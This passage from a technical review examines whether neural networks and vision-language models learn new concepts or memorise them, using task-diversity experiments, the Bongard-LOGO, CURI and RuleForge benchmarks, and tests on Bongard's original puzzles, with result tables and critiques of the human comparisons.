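These thresholds cannot be converted into numbers of categories, because an object class is not equivalent to a list of eight numbers and the threshold changes with the size of the network, the penalty on its weights and the difficulty of the task. The regression results therefore don't show that miniImageNet's 64 classes are far too few or that the 14,929 concepts of *CURI* are nearly enough. They do show that, for a given network and type of task, training on too few concepts leads the network to memorise answers, and training on more can prevent this.

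Most of the networks have two to twelve layers and learn from artificial data. Large language models have far more capacity, which often favoured memorising in these experiments, but they also train on far more varied data. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide text into tasks and count them, so it is unclear whether a language model would fall above or below a threshold in the number of tasks.

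A further limit is that the new tasks are of the same kind as the training tasks. In the regression experiments, both are linear functions. Ridge regression works for this whole family, so a network that has learned it only has to infer which function produced the examples. The same is true of unseen Markov chains, urns and Omniglot characters. In terms of the distinction drawn for image benchmarks, the networks have stopped memorising individual concepts but may still have memorised the kind of concept.

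Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions for a classification task and for small nonlinear functions, but they trained and tested each network within a single task family. Reviewing other work, they report that transformers largely fail when the relation between inputs and outputs changes in kind between training and test, even after training on diverse tasks. Transformers also fail when every test task is orthogonal to the training tasks. The experiments on task diversity mostly varied the number of training tasks within a family, and rarely the number of families.

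## Benchmarks that generate concepts from a grammar

A grammar can keep generating new concepts and can also vary the kind of distinction that defines them, which most experiments on task diversity did not do. Bongard-LOGO and CURI, the two benchmarks from the 2020 argument, were designed to do both, and the first networks tested on them did poorly. The best solvers have since matched human performance on two of Bongard-LOGO's four test sets, though it is less clear that they did so by forming concepts.

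### Shapes from drawing programs

A Bongard-LOGO problem has six positive drawings that follow a rule and six negative drawings that break it. The learner then labels two more drawings, one of each kind, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Nie and colleagues generated 12,000 of these problems with programs in LOGO, a language that moves a pen around a page. Each instruction draws one stroke. For example, "line(zigzag, 0.5, 0.5)" draws a zigzag line, and the two numbers set its length and angle on scales from 0 to 1. Size, position and orientation vary at random and are never part of the rule.

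In the 3,600 free-form problems, the concept is the sequence of strokes. The generator makes difficult negatives by changing one instruction, for example by turning a straight line into a zigzag, so the learner has to attend to the style of every stroke.

The 4,000 basic problems use 627 shapes designed by people, such as a fan and a trapezoid. The concept in each problem is one of these shapes or a pair of them. Stroke style no longer matters, so a trapezoid made of tiny circles still counts as a trapezoid.

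The other 4,400 problems use the same 627 shapes, but their concepts are made from 25 abstract attributes, such as being convex or symmetric, alone or in combination. There are 220 of these concepts, with 20 problems each.

A learner therefore can't decide in advance whether a zigzag is important. Even the number of lines in a drawing can depend on the other drawings. Nie and colleagues show a shape that has four straight lines if a line continues through a crossing and six if the crossing splits it. The learner can tell which count applies only from the support set.

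### How much of the benchmark is unbounded

The free-form vocabulary is finite but far too large to list. There are a billion possible nine-stroke programs if length and angle are ignored, and there would be 2.6 × 10¹⁴ if each stroke could have just two lengths and two angles. Training shapes apparently have at most eight strokes, which still allows about 111 million programs, ignoring length and angle. Outside the test set there are only 3,000 free-form problems, fewer than one for every 37,000 of those programs.

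The other problems have a much smaller vocabulary. The 627 shapes form 196,251 pairs, and the 25 attributes form 300. A network could learn each shape or attribute separately, much as it learns the 64 training classes of miniImageNet, and then be tested on new pairs of them. The claim about infinite vocabulary therefore applies to 30 per cent of the benchmark.

### Networks and people in 2020

Nie and colleagues used 9,300 problems for training, 900 for validation and 1,800 for testing. They divided the test problems into four sets, each with a different kind of novelty. The table shows the accuracy of the best network and of two groups of people on these sets. The human results for the two abstract sets are combined.

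| Test set | Problems | What is new | Best network (%) | "Experts" (%) | "Amateurs" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 600 | Shapes one stroke longer than any in training | 66.3 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| Basic | 480 | New pairs of shapes | 73.3 | 99.3 | 90.0 |
| Abstract, new pairs | 400 | 20 new pairs of familiar attributes | 63.9 | 90.7 | 71.0 |
| Abstract, new attribute | 320 | "Has eight straight lines" | 65.4 | 90.7 | 71.0 |

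The best networks on the free-form and basic sets classified queries the way a prototypical network does. All eight methods performed far worse than the experts.

The human figures should be read with care because only 12 people took part. Each attempted 20 random problems from each test set after reading instructions that described every problem type and took 30 to 60 minutes to absorb. Nie and colleagues then split them into two groups of six, based on how long they had spent on the instructions and the problems. The "experts" had followed the instructions carefully and the "amateurs" had skimmed or ignored them, so the labels don't refer to prior skill. Comparing networks with the experts alone makes the gap look larger than comparing them with all 12 people, who averaged about 90 per cent on free-form shapes, 95 on basic shapes and 81 on abstract ones. The amateurs beat the best networks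 on abstract problems by only six or seven points.

People were still clearly ahead on the free-form and basic sets, and they had not practised on 9,300 problems.

### Training on free-form problems alone

Nie and colleagues also built a version consisting entirely of free-form problems, 12,000 in total. It is the most direct test of their claim that an infinite vocabulary prevents memorisation. The table gives accuracy on the training problems and on the free-form test set.

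| Method | Mixed problems: training (%) | Mixed problems: test (%) | Free-form only: training (%) | Free-form only: test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WReN-Bongard, which compares pairs of drawings | 78.7 | 50.1 | 96.4 | 74.5 |
| Meta-Baseline, trained from scratch | 75.4 | 66.3 | 92.4 | 70.8 |
| Prototypical network | 73.3 | 64.6 | 90.5 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary image classifier | 61.4 | 51.9 | 79.9 | 49.8 |

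The image classifier is the clearest case of memorisation. It solved four in five training problems but did no better than chance on new ones. WReN-Bongard was nearly perfect in training and scored 22 points lower at test. An unlimited supply of shapes evidently did not stop networks from overfitting the finite set they trained on, but it did ensure that memorising particular shapes would not raise their test scores.

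The training procedure probably made matters worse. Each network was trained on the same problems 100 times, whereas a network trained on miniImageNet almost never gets the same episode twice. Nie and colleagues published their generator, so later researchers could draw new problems at every step and let the training set grow with the vocabulary.

Excess capacity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, smaller networks needed fewer training tasks before they stopped relying on memorised ones. But when Nie and colleagues shrank two of their networks on the full benchmark, training accuracy fell and test accuracy generally did too.

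Some of the 22-point loss may not be due to memorisation. Every test shape has one more stroke than the longest training shape, so the test shapes are both new and longer. Testing new shapes with stroke counts seen in training would separate the two effects.

The best free-form score rose from 66.3 per cent in the earlier version to 74.5 per cent in the new one. Nie and colleagues expected this increase because the meaning of a stroke no longer changes from one problem type to another. But the new version also contains at least three times as many free-form training problems, so WReN-Bongard's jump from chance to 74.5 per cent could come from the simpler task, the extra training problems or both.

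### What the reviewers objected to

The four NeurIPS reviewers of Nie and colleagues' work liked the benchmark, but several doubted that a low score must mean a failure of concept learning. Two asked whether the networks could process the drawings properly, since the images consist of thin black lines and the networks were designed for photographs. One reviewer added that the task requires complete rotation invariance, which is undesirable in ordinary object recognition but which specialised networks can provide.

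In response, Nie and colleagues trained the same type of network to recognise convex shapes, using 14,000 positive and 14,000 negative drawings, and did the same for shapes with two parts. It classified about 97 per cent of test drawings correctly for both attributes. The drawings vary in orientation, so the result also shows that the network can learn to ignore rotation, at least for these attributes and with this much data.

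The check satisfied the reviewer who had raised this concern most strongly, and it rules out the simplest explanation, that the network cannot process thin lines at all. However, it covers only two attributes of whole shapes, while a free-form problem may depend on the small difference between one zigzag and one straight stroke. The network also had 28,000 labelled drawings per attribute, compared with twelve in a Bongard-LOGO problem.

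The same reviewer thought the choice of test concepts seemed arbitrary, and asked why free-form shapes were only one stroke longer and why the novel attribute was "has eight straight lines" when each attribute could have been held out in turn. Nie and colleagues had picked it because training included other numbers of straight lines, so extending to eight should have been easy. A network that does well on this set has therefore extended a familiar scale by one value, and might have done much worse if convexity had been held out instead.

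Two other reviewers made criticisms that seem fair. One pointed out that the shapes are more limited than Bongard's own, which include filled areas, and that people bring years of richer visual experience to such puzzles. The other wanted to see how older, hand-built methods would perform.

### Learning to recover the program

If the concept behind a free-form shape is its drawing program, a network that can recover programs should do well. Nie and colleagues tried this by changing how the network learned its features. They first trained it to predict a drawing's instructions one by one, using the true program as the correct answer, and then trained it on Bongard-LOGO problems as usual.

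Pretraining the network to predict each drawing's program raised test accuracy to 68.2 per cent on free-form shapes, 75.7 on basic shapes, 67.4 on new pairs of attributes and 71.5 on the new attribute. These results were 2.3, 3.5, 3.5 and 6.8 points higher than those of the same method after self-supervised pretraining. The largest gain was on the new attribute, a count of straight lines, which is presumably easier for a network that has practised listing strokes. The smallest was on free-form shapes, where a correct program would be enough to answer the question. The network therefore probably learned features related to the programs without recovering nine-stroke programs exactly. The method also needed the true program for every training drawing, which nobody has for photographs.

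### Using the support set as a whole

Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas (2023), in *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, found a simpler reason for some of the low scores. Many methods turned each drawing into a list of features without considering the other drawings in the problem. Their remedy has nothing to learn. For each feature, they take the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all the support drawings and replace the feature's value *f* with

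(f − μ) ÷ σ.

They apply the same formula to the query.

Suppose the concept is "convex", and each shape has two features: its size, which is irrelevant, and a convexity feature that is 1 for convex shapes and 0 for the rest. By chance, the positives average 6 in size and the negatives 4, with an overall standard deviation of 3. A convex query has size 2. Its squared distance is 16 from the average positive, (6, 1), and 5 from the average negative, (4, 0), so a nearest-average classifier labels it negative. Standardisation divides differences in size by 3 and doubles differences in convexity. The squared distances become 1.8 and 4.4, and the classifier correctly labels the query positive.

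This step raised average accuracy on Bongard-LOGO from 67.1 to 73.0 per cent for a nearest-average classifier and from 64.4 to 74.2 per cent for one that copies the label of the nearest drawings. Both classifiers used features that the group had trained to place positives together and away from negatives. The group's best method, SVM-Mimic, reached 75.3 per cent. It trains a transformer to predict, from part of the support set, the boundary that a standard classifier would draw from the whole set.

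Nie and colleagues had presented context-dependent perception as a core property of human cognition that networks lacked. Rescaling existing features gave networks a useful part of this property. The classifier still reuses features from training, but it adjusts their importance for each problem.

### Solvers that match people on free-form shapes

Much larger gains followed in 2024. *Triple-CFN* (2024) starts from a conflict between Bongard-LOGO's problem types, where a stroke that matters in one type may not matter in another. One part of its network extracts features from the drawings, and another extracts concepts for combining those features. Training updates the two parts alternately, so each adapts to the other. A penalty keeps the features from duplicating one another, because features tailored too closely to the training concepts might fail on new ones. The network learns its own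 concepts, which the paper calls "inexplicable and elusive to human understanding".

In *D4C*, Song and Yuan (2024) argue that the problem lies in the negative examples, which don't mark the boundaries of a concept precisely enough. They train a second network to generate artificial negatives, as features rather than drawings, that the solver misclassifies as positives. They alternate between training the solver to reject these negatives and training the generator to produce harder ones. They tested this method with Triple-CFN and their own solver, Lico-Net-Bongard.

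| Method | Free-form (%) | Basic (%) | New pairs (%) | New attribute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM-Mimic | 73.3 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| Triple-CFN | 92.0 | 98.2 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Triple-CFN with artificial negatives | 92.8 | 98.8 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| Lico-Net-Bongard with rotated and flipped training drawings | 94.1 | 99.3 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| The same, with artificial negatives | 95.0 | 99.6 | 84.1 | 84.0 |

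The best solvers score about the same as the 2020 experts on free-form and basic shapes. With six experts and a standard deviation of 7 points, a lead of 3 points on free-form shapes means little. On abstract problems, the solvers score above the amateurs but roughly seven points below the experts. Artificial negatives helped Triple-CFN by less than a point on each set, so most of the progress since SVM-Mimic must have come from something else. Raghuraman and colleagues note that Song and Yuan's methods use larger image networks, which makes it hard to tell how much the new designs contribute.

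Triple-CFN with artificial negatives is right on 94.3 per cent of all training problems and 92.8 per cent of free-form test problems, although the test shapes are one stroke longer than the training shapes, as in the free-form experiment of 2020. The extra stroke evidently need not lower accuracy much, which makes it more likely that the 22-point loss in the 2020 experiment was mostly due to overfitting. However, the extra stroke might have lowered a different network's accuracy more.

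A free-form problem may not require much conceptualising. All six positives show the same shape or shapes, turned and resized, so a network with a good enough measure of similarity can check whether the query matches them. The network has never seen these shapes, so it needs more than a stored list, but the type of comparison is always the same. The problems on which networks still trail people are those that require choosing among attributes, even though these problems draw on only 25 attributes and 627 shapes.

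A further result suggests that a solver can score highly without forming shared concepts. Song and Yuan examined a version of their solver built for Raven's matrices, puzzles that require completing a three-by-three grid of pictures. It answered about 99 per cent correctly. They then gave it 20 puzzles with identical rules and compared its internal representations of the rule. These matched within a puzzle but not between puzzles, so the network had no common representation of the rule.

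The other result comes from Raghuraman and colleagues, who tested whether networks trained on Bongard-LOGO could solve roughly 200 problems from the collection that grew from Bongard's originals. Their best method scored 61.3 per cent, where guessing gives 50, so training on a huge vocabulary of line shapes helped little with puzzles about other things. Song and Yuan's stronger solvers might do better, but the weak transfer supports the reviewer who found the benchmark narrower than the hundred puzzles that inspired it.

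### CURI's grammar of scenes

CURI's concepts describe scenes with several objects. Vedantam and colleagues built the grammar from five properties (colour, shape, material, size and location), comparisons such as "greater than", a counting operation, and the quantifiers "all", "any" and "there exists". Testing a scene for the concept "there is a blue object and all the rest are squares" means finding a blue object *x*, then checking that every other object is a square.

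They sampled two million expressions and discarded empty comparisons, such as asking whether an object has the same colour as itself. They also discarded concepts that were true too often to be interesting, or too rarely to provide enough example scenes. This left 14,929 concepts, each true in at least 10 of their 990,000 scenes and in no more than a tenth of them.

Several concepts usually fit the 5 positive scenes in a support set, so how far a learner can narrow them down depends on the choice of the 20 negatives. Suppose the true concept is "all objects are blue and the same size", but every positive scene also fits the rival concept "fewer than four objects". A random negative may rule out neither. CURI's "hard" negatives rule out a rival because they satisfy it but not the true concept, as a scene with three objects of different colours would here.

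Vedantam and colleagues presented the same concepts as images, as written lists of each object's properties, and as sounds. In the sound version, each object is a note whose instrument represents the object's colour and whose pitch represents its vertical position. The lists remove the need to interpret images, a change that one of Bongard-LOGO's reviewers had wanted to see.

A network that has learned a concept only roughly can still get a perfect score on a small query set, so the main measure is mean average precision. The network ranks 44,787 scenes by how well each seems to fit the concept, and it scores 100 per cent only if it ranks every scene that fits above every scene that doesn't. The next table shows the best network on each test, with hard negatives. All the networks in the study are variants of the prototypical network.

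| What is new in the test concepts | Best score (%) | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the scenes | 63.9 | Lists |
| The concept, chosen at random | 60.8 | Images |
| A colour combined with a location | 62.1 | Images |
| A colour combined with a material | 57.9 | Lists |
| A property combined with a number | 57.4 | Lists |
| Length, from at most 10 symbols to more than 10 | 52.8 | Lists |
| A colour combined with "and" or "or" | 51.1 | Lists |
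| A shape that no training concept mentions | 30.9 | Lists |
| Colours that no training concept mentions | 15.9 | Lists |

The first two rows show a difference of only about three points between familiar concepts and a random selection of new ones. If networks looked up whole concepts from training, they should do far better on the familiar ones. Trained on thousands of concepts that share parts, they apparently relied on something more general than a stored list.

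The weak oracle is an ideal learner that knows only the training concepts, and the strong oracle also knows the test concepts. On familiar concepts, the two oracles make the same predictions, and the networks did worse than both. Part of the networks' deficit on the other tests must therefore come from handling uncertainty poorly rather than from the novelty of the concepts.

### Between the weak and the strong oracle

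On most of the tests with new concepts, the best type of network, when given lists, scored above the weak oracle but well below the strong one. As the "red and square" example showed, a network can beat the weak oracle by reusing features, without inferring a compound rule, so these scores are consistent with either feature reuse or concept formation.

Counting was the exception. Test concepts asked for combinations such as "exactly three squares", when training had paired squares only with other numbers. Networks did worse than the weak oracle, so they would have scored higher by applying the training concepts correctly, without composing anything. With images as input, a network that averaged over the scene scored 48.5 per cent and a transformer scored 32.4, although transformers were among the best on several other tests. With easy negatives, the best networks beat the weak oracle. Scores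 in both conditions varied by several points from run to run, so the exact distance from the oracle is uncertain.

The hardest test involved colours that no training concept had mentioned. Training scenes contained yellow, purple and cyan objects, but no rule depended on those colours. The compositionality gap between the strong and weak oracles is 86.5 points on this test. Since the strong oracle can score at most 100 per cent, the weak one scores at most 13.5. The best network scores 15.9 per cent, barely above that maximum.

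This resembles the experiment by Ren and colleagues in which features learned from some facial attributes worked less well for others. The failure in CURI is more severe, and errors in visual perception cannot explain it because the lists name the colour of every object. But the network learns its own numerical code for each colour word, and nothing in training rewarded it for keeping yellow distinct from cyan, or for treating "yellow" as a possible value in a rule of the form "all objects are of one particular colour".

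Vedantam and colleagues also trained networks to write out the concept as well as label the scenes, to teach the grammar more directly. This added 2.8 points on average and made no reliable difference to counting. A larger vocabulary of rules and some training in writing them were not enough to make a network perform as if it had learned the grammar.

CURI does not seem to have had a series of later solvers like Bongard-LOGO's, so its reference scores still come from the networks of 2020. It is an open question whether current methods would close the gap on counting or on new colours.

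### Choosing a rule and stating it

Bongard-LOGO and CURI score a learner on the labels it assigns, whereas solvers of Bongard's own puzzles had to state the rule in words. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) restores that requirement in a benchmark of 108,797 generated problems, each with six positive and six negative scenes. A model has to pick the rule from a list of options and also explain it in its own words. A smaller language model marks the explanations, and it agreed with human markers 94 per cent of the time.

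The problems again far outnumber the concepts. They are all built from 62 base rules, alone or combined, and miniImageNet has about the same number of training classes. One test uses new scenes for rules seen in training. Another uses 24 combinations not seen in training, such as "more outlined than filled objects, and every filled object above the rest". The negatives for each combination satisfy one half of the rule and break the other, so neither familiar half is enough to separate positives from negatives.

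OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, with no training on the benchmark, chose the right rule in 84.1 per cent of problems with new combinations, but its free-form explanation was right in only 5.3 per cent. On familiar rules, the figures were 68.8 and 21.3 per cent. Recognising a rule among a few options is evidently much easier than finding it among all the rules one could state.

The marking of explanations may be too harsh, because twelve scenes can fit more than one rule and the marker accepts only the intended one. The generator excludes some accidental differences between the two sets, such as different numbers of objects, but it cannot exclude every alternative rule. An answer that names only half of a combined rule presumably also counts as wrong. Even so, the drop from 84 to 5 per cent is too large to attribute to marking alone without further evidence.

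Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-6-Sol rules in words and asked for programs that draw matching and non-matching scenes. For the new combinations, 83.4 per cent of the scenes were correct, so difficulty in expressing such rules is unlikely to explain the model's errors with pictures. Its main problem was inferring the rules from the pictures. UniLIP, a smaller model that the group had trained, showed the same weakness. For new combinations, its programs produced correct scenes 50.1 per cent of the time when it was given the true rule, and 21.2 per cent when it had to use its own description of the examples.

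Training on the benchmark helped unevenly. It raised UniLIP's accuracy at choosing rules from 64.1 to 85.0 per cent on familiar rules and from 37.6 to 66.0 per cent on new combinations. Another small model, Qwen3-VL, rose from 42.3 to 87.3 per cent on familiar rules but fell from 62.5 to 58.7 per cent on new combinations. Each model had only one training run, so the four-point drop may not be reliable. Still, Qwen3-VL gained 45 points on the rules it had practised and nothing on new combinations of them. Critics attributed this pattern to fixed categories, but here it appeared in a benchmark that generates its problems.

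## Tests of pretrained vision-language models on open-ended concepts

Xu and colleagues kept 24 combinations of rules out of the puzzles they trained Qwen3-VL on, but they had no control over what the model had learned earlier, when its developers trained it on a huge collection of images and text. Every test of a vision-language model has this difficulty. Developers don't publish a list of the concepts in their training data, and it isn't clear how anyone would make one, since captions and articles aren't divided into concepts.

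Experimenters know which concepts a network saw in training if it was trained only on miniImageNet or CURI. Calculating the compositionality gap requires this knowledge, so nobody can calculate it for a model trained on the web. A concept that counts as new in the benchmark may have appeared thousands of times in that model's training data.

A model may score higher because its training data included the puzzle, the concept or the format. If the data included the exact puzzle with its answer, the model may only have to recall the answer, which is memorisation in the ordinary sense. If the data included the concept, such as "triangle", the model still has to work out from the examples that the rule is about triangles, as an adult solving the same puzzle does. Training on many puzzles of one format can also teach a model what sort of rule to expect, much as training on Omniglot taught networks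 to sort by character.

### Bongard's hundred problems

Solvers of Bongard's original puzzles have to state the rules in words. Some rules are simple, such as triangles on the left and quadrilaterals on the right. In problem 19, the shapes on one side have a horizontal "neck" and those on the other have a vertical one, a distinction few people will have used as a category before. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) take the essence of the puzzles to be that each one can require a new visual feature.

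Early programs solved few Bongard problems. *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2018) mentions one that could reliably solve only about ten, and proposes a grammar of visual concepts instead. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt et al., 2024) tested eight vision-language models on all hundred problems. Each model saw a problem's twelve drawings in a single image and had to give a rule for each side. In an easier version, it had to pick the right pair of rules from a list of all 100 pairs, or from a list of ten. The table shows how many problems some of the models solved, averaged over three attempts.

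| Model | Stated the rule | Picked it from 100 | Picked it from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| Qwen2VL | 14 | 11 | 66 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 |
| Guessing | about 0 | 1 | 10 |

The solutions to all hundred problems are on a public website, to which Wüst and colleagues link, so a model's training data may well include them. A high score is therefore doubtful evidence that a model can learn something new. The low scores are more informative. The middle column suggests that the published answers helped these models little. Giving GPT-4o the complete list of solutions did not raise its score, and o1 solved only 14 more problems with it. A vague memory of the list would presumably have helped even less. A model that had learned to connect each drawing with its solution would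 have scored far higher than any of these.

Wüst and colleagues also recruited people online and analysed the answers of 20 who attempted 99 problems each. The average participant solved about 47 and the best five about 63, according to Langenfeld and colleagues. Participants spent only about 55 seconds on each problem, so these figures are not an upper limit on what people can do. Wüst and colleagues conclude that a significant gap remains between people and machines, although o1 solved only four fewer problems than the average participant. The models' errors look stranger than that small gap suggests, because the models failed every attempt at problem 8, where the shapes are on the right in one set of drawings and on the left in the other.

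Langenfeld and colleagues later got 44 correct rules from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 51 when programs checked its proposals. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones score much higher on other tests, so these results don't reflect what models can do at the end of 2026.

### Photographs and free-form concepts

Two later benchmarks replaced the drawings with photographs. Bongard-HOI uses interactions between people and objects, such as reading a laptop. It has about 53,000 problems but only 242 concepts, each pairing an action with an object. The concepts came from an existing labelled image collection, so the vocabulary is closed in the same way as miniImageNet's.

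Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Bongard-OpenWorld*, wanted concepts without a fixed list or structure. They reduced about three million web captions to their meaningful words and counted every sequence of two to five such words. They divided the sequences into groups of 300 and picked frequent ones from each group, such as "animals are running". They got about a quarter of the final concepts by asking paid annotators for ideas that need general knowledge, such as "a building in US capital" or "a plate of high-calorie food".

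For each concept, ChatGPT wrote ten positive descriptions, which added distracting details, and ten negative ones, which fitted only part of the concept. Annotators then searched the web for photographs matching the descriptions. The negatives for "animals are running" might show animals at rest, so recognising animals is not enough. To make the queries difficult, Wu and colleagues chose the positive query that CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, placed farthest from the average positive example.

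The resulting benchmark has 1,010 problems, divided into 610 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Each problem has a different concept, so a learner gains nothing by storing whole concepts from the training problems. In the original study, the best few-shot learner classified 64 per cent of queries correctly and people classified 91 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

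Any test of an open vocabulary contains only a finite sample of it, and the sampling method affects what the test measures. Most concepts in Bongard-OpenWorld are there because their words often appear together in web captions, which makes them natural but also likely to be familiar to a model trained on such captions. The annotators' concepts may be rarer, but a model could know those too. Although the benchmark is a good test of whether a learner can pick out a concept from an enormous range of possibilities, it is therefore a weak test of whether the learner can form one it has never met.

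Its sample is also small. With two queries for each of 200 problems, luck in the choice of problems could move a score of 64 per cent by about five points either way. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, also found numerous annotation errors in the dataset when they examined their method's failures.

A third photographic set, Bongard-RWR, comes from a 2025 study by Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk, who compared drawn Bongard problems with real-world versions. It uses real objects to illustrate abstract concepts of the kind Bongard drew, such as round versus not round. The same group's Bongard-RWR+ extends the idea to finer-grained concepts. A photograph's usual caption is little help with such concepts, because a caption for a picture of a plate rarely mentions that the plate is round.

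### Comparing a query with the whole support set

A single photograph contains many possible concepts. One Bongard-HOI problem from Raghuraman and colleagues has the concept "read laptop", and every photograph in it, positive or negative, includes a laptop. Someone who looks at all twelve can see that laptops don't separate the positives from the negatives, and start looking at what the people are doing. A method that processes each photograph separately cannot make this comparison, and the laptop may dominate its description of every image.

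A simplified case shows how much subtracting the support set's average can matter. Suppose a network describes each photograph with two numbers, one for laptops and one for reading. The positives are all (5, 1) and the negatives all (5, −1). Networks like CLIP usually measure the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, where 1 means the same direction. A new photograph of someone reading on a laptop, also (5, 1), has a similarity of 1 to the positives and 24/26, or 0.92, to the negatives, so a little noise could make it appear closer to the negatives. The average of the support set is (5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) for the positives and the new photograph and (0, −1) for the negatives. The new photograph's similarity is now 1 to the positives and −1 to the negatives.

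This subtraction is half of the standardisation that improved scores on Bongard-LOGO. On Bongard-HOI, the best earlier methods had scored between 66 and 69 per cent, and Raghuraman and colleagues reached 76.4 per cent with SVM-Mimic, using features from CLIP. They trained SVM-Mimic on many problems with some deliberately wrong labels, so part of the improvement comes from this training. But several simple classifiers gained from standardisation alone, as they had on Bongard-LOGO.

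Captions can cause the same loss. In one method Wu and colleagues tried, a vision-language model captions each photograph separately, and a language model then searches the captions for the rule. If the caption for the first photograph is "a woman in a café with a laptop", the language model has no information about whether she is reading. In another version, the language model can generate further questions about the images after comparing the captions. None of the methods in the 2023 study matched people.

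### Failing to see and failing to find the rule

A model can get a Bongard problem wrong because it misreads the drawings or because it reads them correctly but misses the rule. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst et al.) separates these causes by telling each model the two concepts, such as horizontal and vertical, and asking which one applies to each of the twelve drawings. It reports that models still made mistakes, even on concepts as elementary as the direction in which a spiral turns, and these mistakes can't come from a failure to think of the rule.

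Langenfeld and colleagues ran a similar test that included examples. The model received the rule and five labelled drawings from each side, then had to classify the remaining pair. They repeated this six times per problem so that every drawing was classified once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 83.5 per cent correctly and GPT-4o 77.5 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Claude's accuracy was 97 per cent on problems about size but only 74 per cent on problems about spatial relations, so it had more trouble seeing where things were than how big they were.

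Finding the rule was a separate difficulty from applying it. In problem 75, a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc. Models did about as well as people on earlier problems about triangles and about concavity, but the model never produced a rule combining the two, so it could not solve the problem. If Claude's errors with the rule given were spread evenly over all problems, it would classify all twelve drawings correctly in only about one problem in nine (0.835¹² is about 0.11), yet it produced an acceptable rule for 44 of 99 problems. Either the errors are concentrated in certain problems, or a model can often find a rule without reading every drawing correctly.

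The same group tried to improve both steps by combining language with programs. The model first proposes twelve rules in words, then tries to write a short program for each that measures the relevant property. For example, a program can tell elongated shapes from compact ones by calculating how close each shape is to a circle, but it needs a cut-off, which a language model has no good way to choose. An optimisation procedure therefore tries 15 values and keeps the one that best separates the labelled drawings. If no program classifies at least 90 per cent of the drawings correctly, the system goes back to querying the model directly.

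With the rule given, the combination raised Claude's accuracy from 83.5 to 86.5 per cent overall and from 74 to 82 per cent on spatial problems. Without the rule, it raised the number of problems Claude solved from 44 to 51, and the number GPT-4o solved from 24 to 31. Langenfeld and colleagues point out that 51 is above the human average. The comparison is uneven, though, because their prompts gave solutions to other Bongard problems as examples, including the three just before the one being tested.

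The vision-language programs of Wüst and colleagues separate perception from rule search more strictly. A vision-language model lists objects, properties and actions in the support images, and describes every image in those terms. A search procedure then builds candidate rules, without using the model again, from a grammar with "and", "or", "not" and counting. It picks the rule that classifies the most support images correctly and breaks ties in favour of the most probable. This is close to the ideal learner with a prior over a grammar, except that the vocabulary is different for every problem.

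The prior favours words that apply mainly to the positives. A word's weight is proportional to

(n₊ ÷ N₊) × (n₊ ÷ (n₊ + n₋)),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative images it describes, and N₊ is the number of positives. A word that fits all six positives and two negatives has a weight of 0.75. One that fits three positives and no negatives has a weight of 0.5.

The table compares three models questioned directly with the same models combined with program search. The scores are percentages, and guessing gives 50. CLEVR-Hans3 uses computer-generated scenes of several objects and complex rules.

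| Model | Method | Bongard-HOI | Bongard-OpenWorld | Bongard-RWR | CLEVR-Hans3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | Direct | 60.5 | 59.2 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | Program search | 77.7 | 67.5 | 53.9 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Direct | 65.2 | 66.2 | 49.7 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Program search | 68.8 | 62.9 | 49.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Direct | 69.0 | 68.5 | 55.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Program search | 74.5 | 66.3 | 58.3 | 66.1 |

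On CLEVR-Hans3, the models scored no better than chance when asked directly, but a search procedure did much better using the models' own descriptions, so their main problem there was finding the rule. Wüst and colleagues confirmed that the search produced most of the gain, since a language model reasoning over the same descriptions did not match it. However, the benchmark has only three rules, so the exact figures depend heavily on each one.

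Visual perception also affected accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3. One model often left size out of its descriptions, though some rules depended on it. Adding a function that queried each object's size relative to the others raised accuracy to 96 per cent.

On Bongard-RWR, searching for programs helped little, and scores stayed close to chance. Either the models didn't mention the relevant property, or the grammar couldn't express it, as with spatial relations. On Bongard-OpenWorld, the search lowered two of the three scores, which Wüst and colleagues attribute to incorrect labels. A search that must fit every example will also fit the errors, whereas a loosely worded rule can still hold despite them.

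The search improved with more examples. With 20 images for the concept "carrying surfboard", it selected "holding", which fitted 96 per cent of them. With 100 images, it found a rule that included holding, walking and a surfboard. The theory of ideal learners predicts this improvement, since extra examples eliminate rules that are nearly right. When the models received the extra images directly, however, their accuracy stayed level or fell.

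RuleForge's drawing test also supplies the rule. For familiar rules, UniLIP's scenes were correct 79.4 per cent of the time when it was given the true rule and 38.7 per cent of the time when it used its own description of the examples. The difference could come from misreading the pictures or from missing the rule, and the test can't separate the two.

The most recent of these results are GPT-6-Sol's on RuleForge, from October 2026. The model had not trained on the benchmark, so the distinction between "familiar" rules and "new" combinations did not apply to it. It still explained the "familiar" rules correctly four times as often as the "new" combinations. This difference must come from the combinations being harder to state or from the marking. A similar drop in a model that did train on the benchmark therefore can't count entirely as a failure on new concepts.

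### ARC-AGI

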